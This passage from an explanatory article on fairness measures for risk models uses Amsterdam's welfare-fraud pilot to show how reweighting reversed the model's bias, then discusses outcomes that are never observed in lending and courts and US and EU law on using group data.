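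The city aimed to equalise the false positive share rather than to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds. This share is the number of wrongly flagged applicants divided by the total number of applicants in the group, or (1 − π_a)FPR_a. In one set of results for the original model, it was 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants. Their false positive rates were much further apart, at 25.9% and 43.9%. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. With those base rates, equal shares of 14% would still leave false positive rates of 26% and 35%.

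The two measures nearly coincide when few applications in either group deserve investigation, because almost everyone is then at risk of a false alarm. They diverge in data like the training set, where more than half the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy". In the real population, caseworkers flagged only about 7%.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers' errors, which gave it a baseline for the model. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, using figures from Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

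| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before launch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the opposite among the other cases. The difference almost disappeared in the test. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

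In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and €35,000 on a consultancy contract. It went back to using caseworkers, whose errors had affected women and Dutch nationals more.

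### Why the gap changed

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, since cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than in the real population. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but a low threshold does not by itself explain why the model now disadvantaged the opposite groups.

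A change in base rates is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose, using the earlier figures for the original model, that the city had equalized the false positive shares at 14%, and that base rates had then fallen to 7% in both groups while error rates stayed the same. The shares would have risen to 25% for Dutch applicants and 32% for non-Dutch applicants, which is the opposite of the pilot's gap against Dutch applicants.

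Chance may account for part of the result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The true numbers may differ, but the pilot was too small to show convincingly whether the correction worked.

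The correction itself is another possible cause. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studies the same technique in simulations and concludes that reweighting may work well when the goal is to give groups equal rates of positive predictions, and when the model favours one group too much and another too little. In other conditions it can have unwanted effects, which fall most heavily on small groups with high base rates and don't show up in parity measures or overall accuracy. Amsterdam had a different goal, an equal share of false alarms. Because the model did not use nationality, reweighting could change its decisions only through other features. If those features were related to nationality differently among the pilot's applicants, the correction could have been too strong.

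Lighthouse Reports found that even in the successful test before launch, reweighting widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for differences by parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned it that reweighting could fail to protect people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

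There is little else to compare this pilot with. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a working public employment system using five years of decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems remain comparatively rare. Some risk tools have been tested in randomised trials. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one in Virginia, where agencies that used a risk tool were nearly twice as likely to release defendants, and those they released were less risky on average. Such trials show that institutions can test a tool properly in the field, but they measure its overall benefits, not the effect of equalising error rates.

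### Outcomes that nobody observes

Checking equal opportunity or equalized odds requires outcomes for refused applicants too, which a lender doesn't have. Suppose it approves 300 of 1,000 applicants in a group, and 240 of them repay. Its precision is 80%, but its true positive rate depends on what the 700 refused applicants would have done:

| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate | False positive rate |
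|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 40% | 46% | 13% |

Lenders can use their ordinary lending records to check predictive parity but not equal opportunity. This gives them a practical reason to prefer predictive parity, whatever its merits as a standard of fairness.

A lender could estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving a few of them at random. If it approved 35 of the 700 and seven repaid, the estimate would be 20%. Its estimated true positive rate would then be about 63%, with a margin of error from roughly 51% to 84%. To narrow that range, the lender would have to make more loans that it expects to lose money on. The credit-score study partly avoids this problem because it counts default on any account, so the outcome doesn't depend on one lender's approval. But it provides little evidence about people who have no credit accounts.

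Courts can't observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. If judges held higher-scoring defendants longer, some of the false positives in the COMPAS table may be people who had less opportunity to reoffend. The measured false positive rates would then be too high, and more so for the group whose members spent more time in custody.

Amsterdam's investigators checked the applications that the model flagged, but the city relied on caseworkers' view that the others needed no investigation. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers tended to overlook one group's mistakes, the city would have underestimated how many of that group's mistakes the model missed.

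### Group data and the law

Lenders in the United States mostly cannot use group-specific thresholds, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to consider race or sex in a credit decision. A lender would have to do so to apply the equal-opportunity thresholds from the credit-score study. The regulation also restricts what lenders may ask applicants, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring, so many lack the data to measure their own gaps between groups.

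A rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in April 2026 weakens the legal reasons to look for such gaps. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, also known as disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that had an unjustified unequal effect. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use such statistical analyses to identify discrimination under the Act.

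The rule also narrows an exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups and might have allowed some group-aware lending. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for these programmes. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account, argues that this practically eliminates for-profit programmes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation.

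Employers face a more explicit ban under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A criminal court that set race-specific detention thresholds would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by showing that the thresholds were narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

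In the European Union, a separate threshold for people of a particular ethnic origin would probably count as direct discrimination in employment, social protection or access to services, unless it qualified as positive action. A court can also stop a system on privacy grounds before anyone measures its error rates. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

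European data protection law also restricts the processing of data about ethnic origin, although the AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The city of Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse Reports individual records, so it ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned only totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Arrangements like this let outsiders check error rates without seeing personal data, but the outsiders have to trust the institution they are auditing.

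Institutions in both the United States and Europe have more freedom to use group data when they build or audit a model than when they decide about a person. This favours group-blind corrections like Amsterdam's, even though they can reduce accuracy more than group-specific thresholds do and are harder to adjust once a model is in use.
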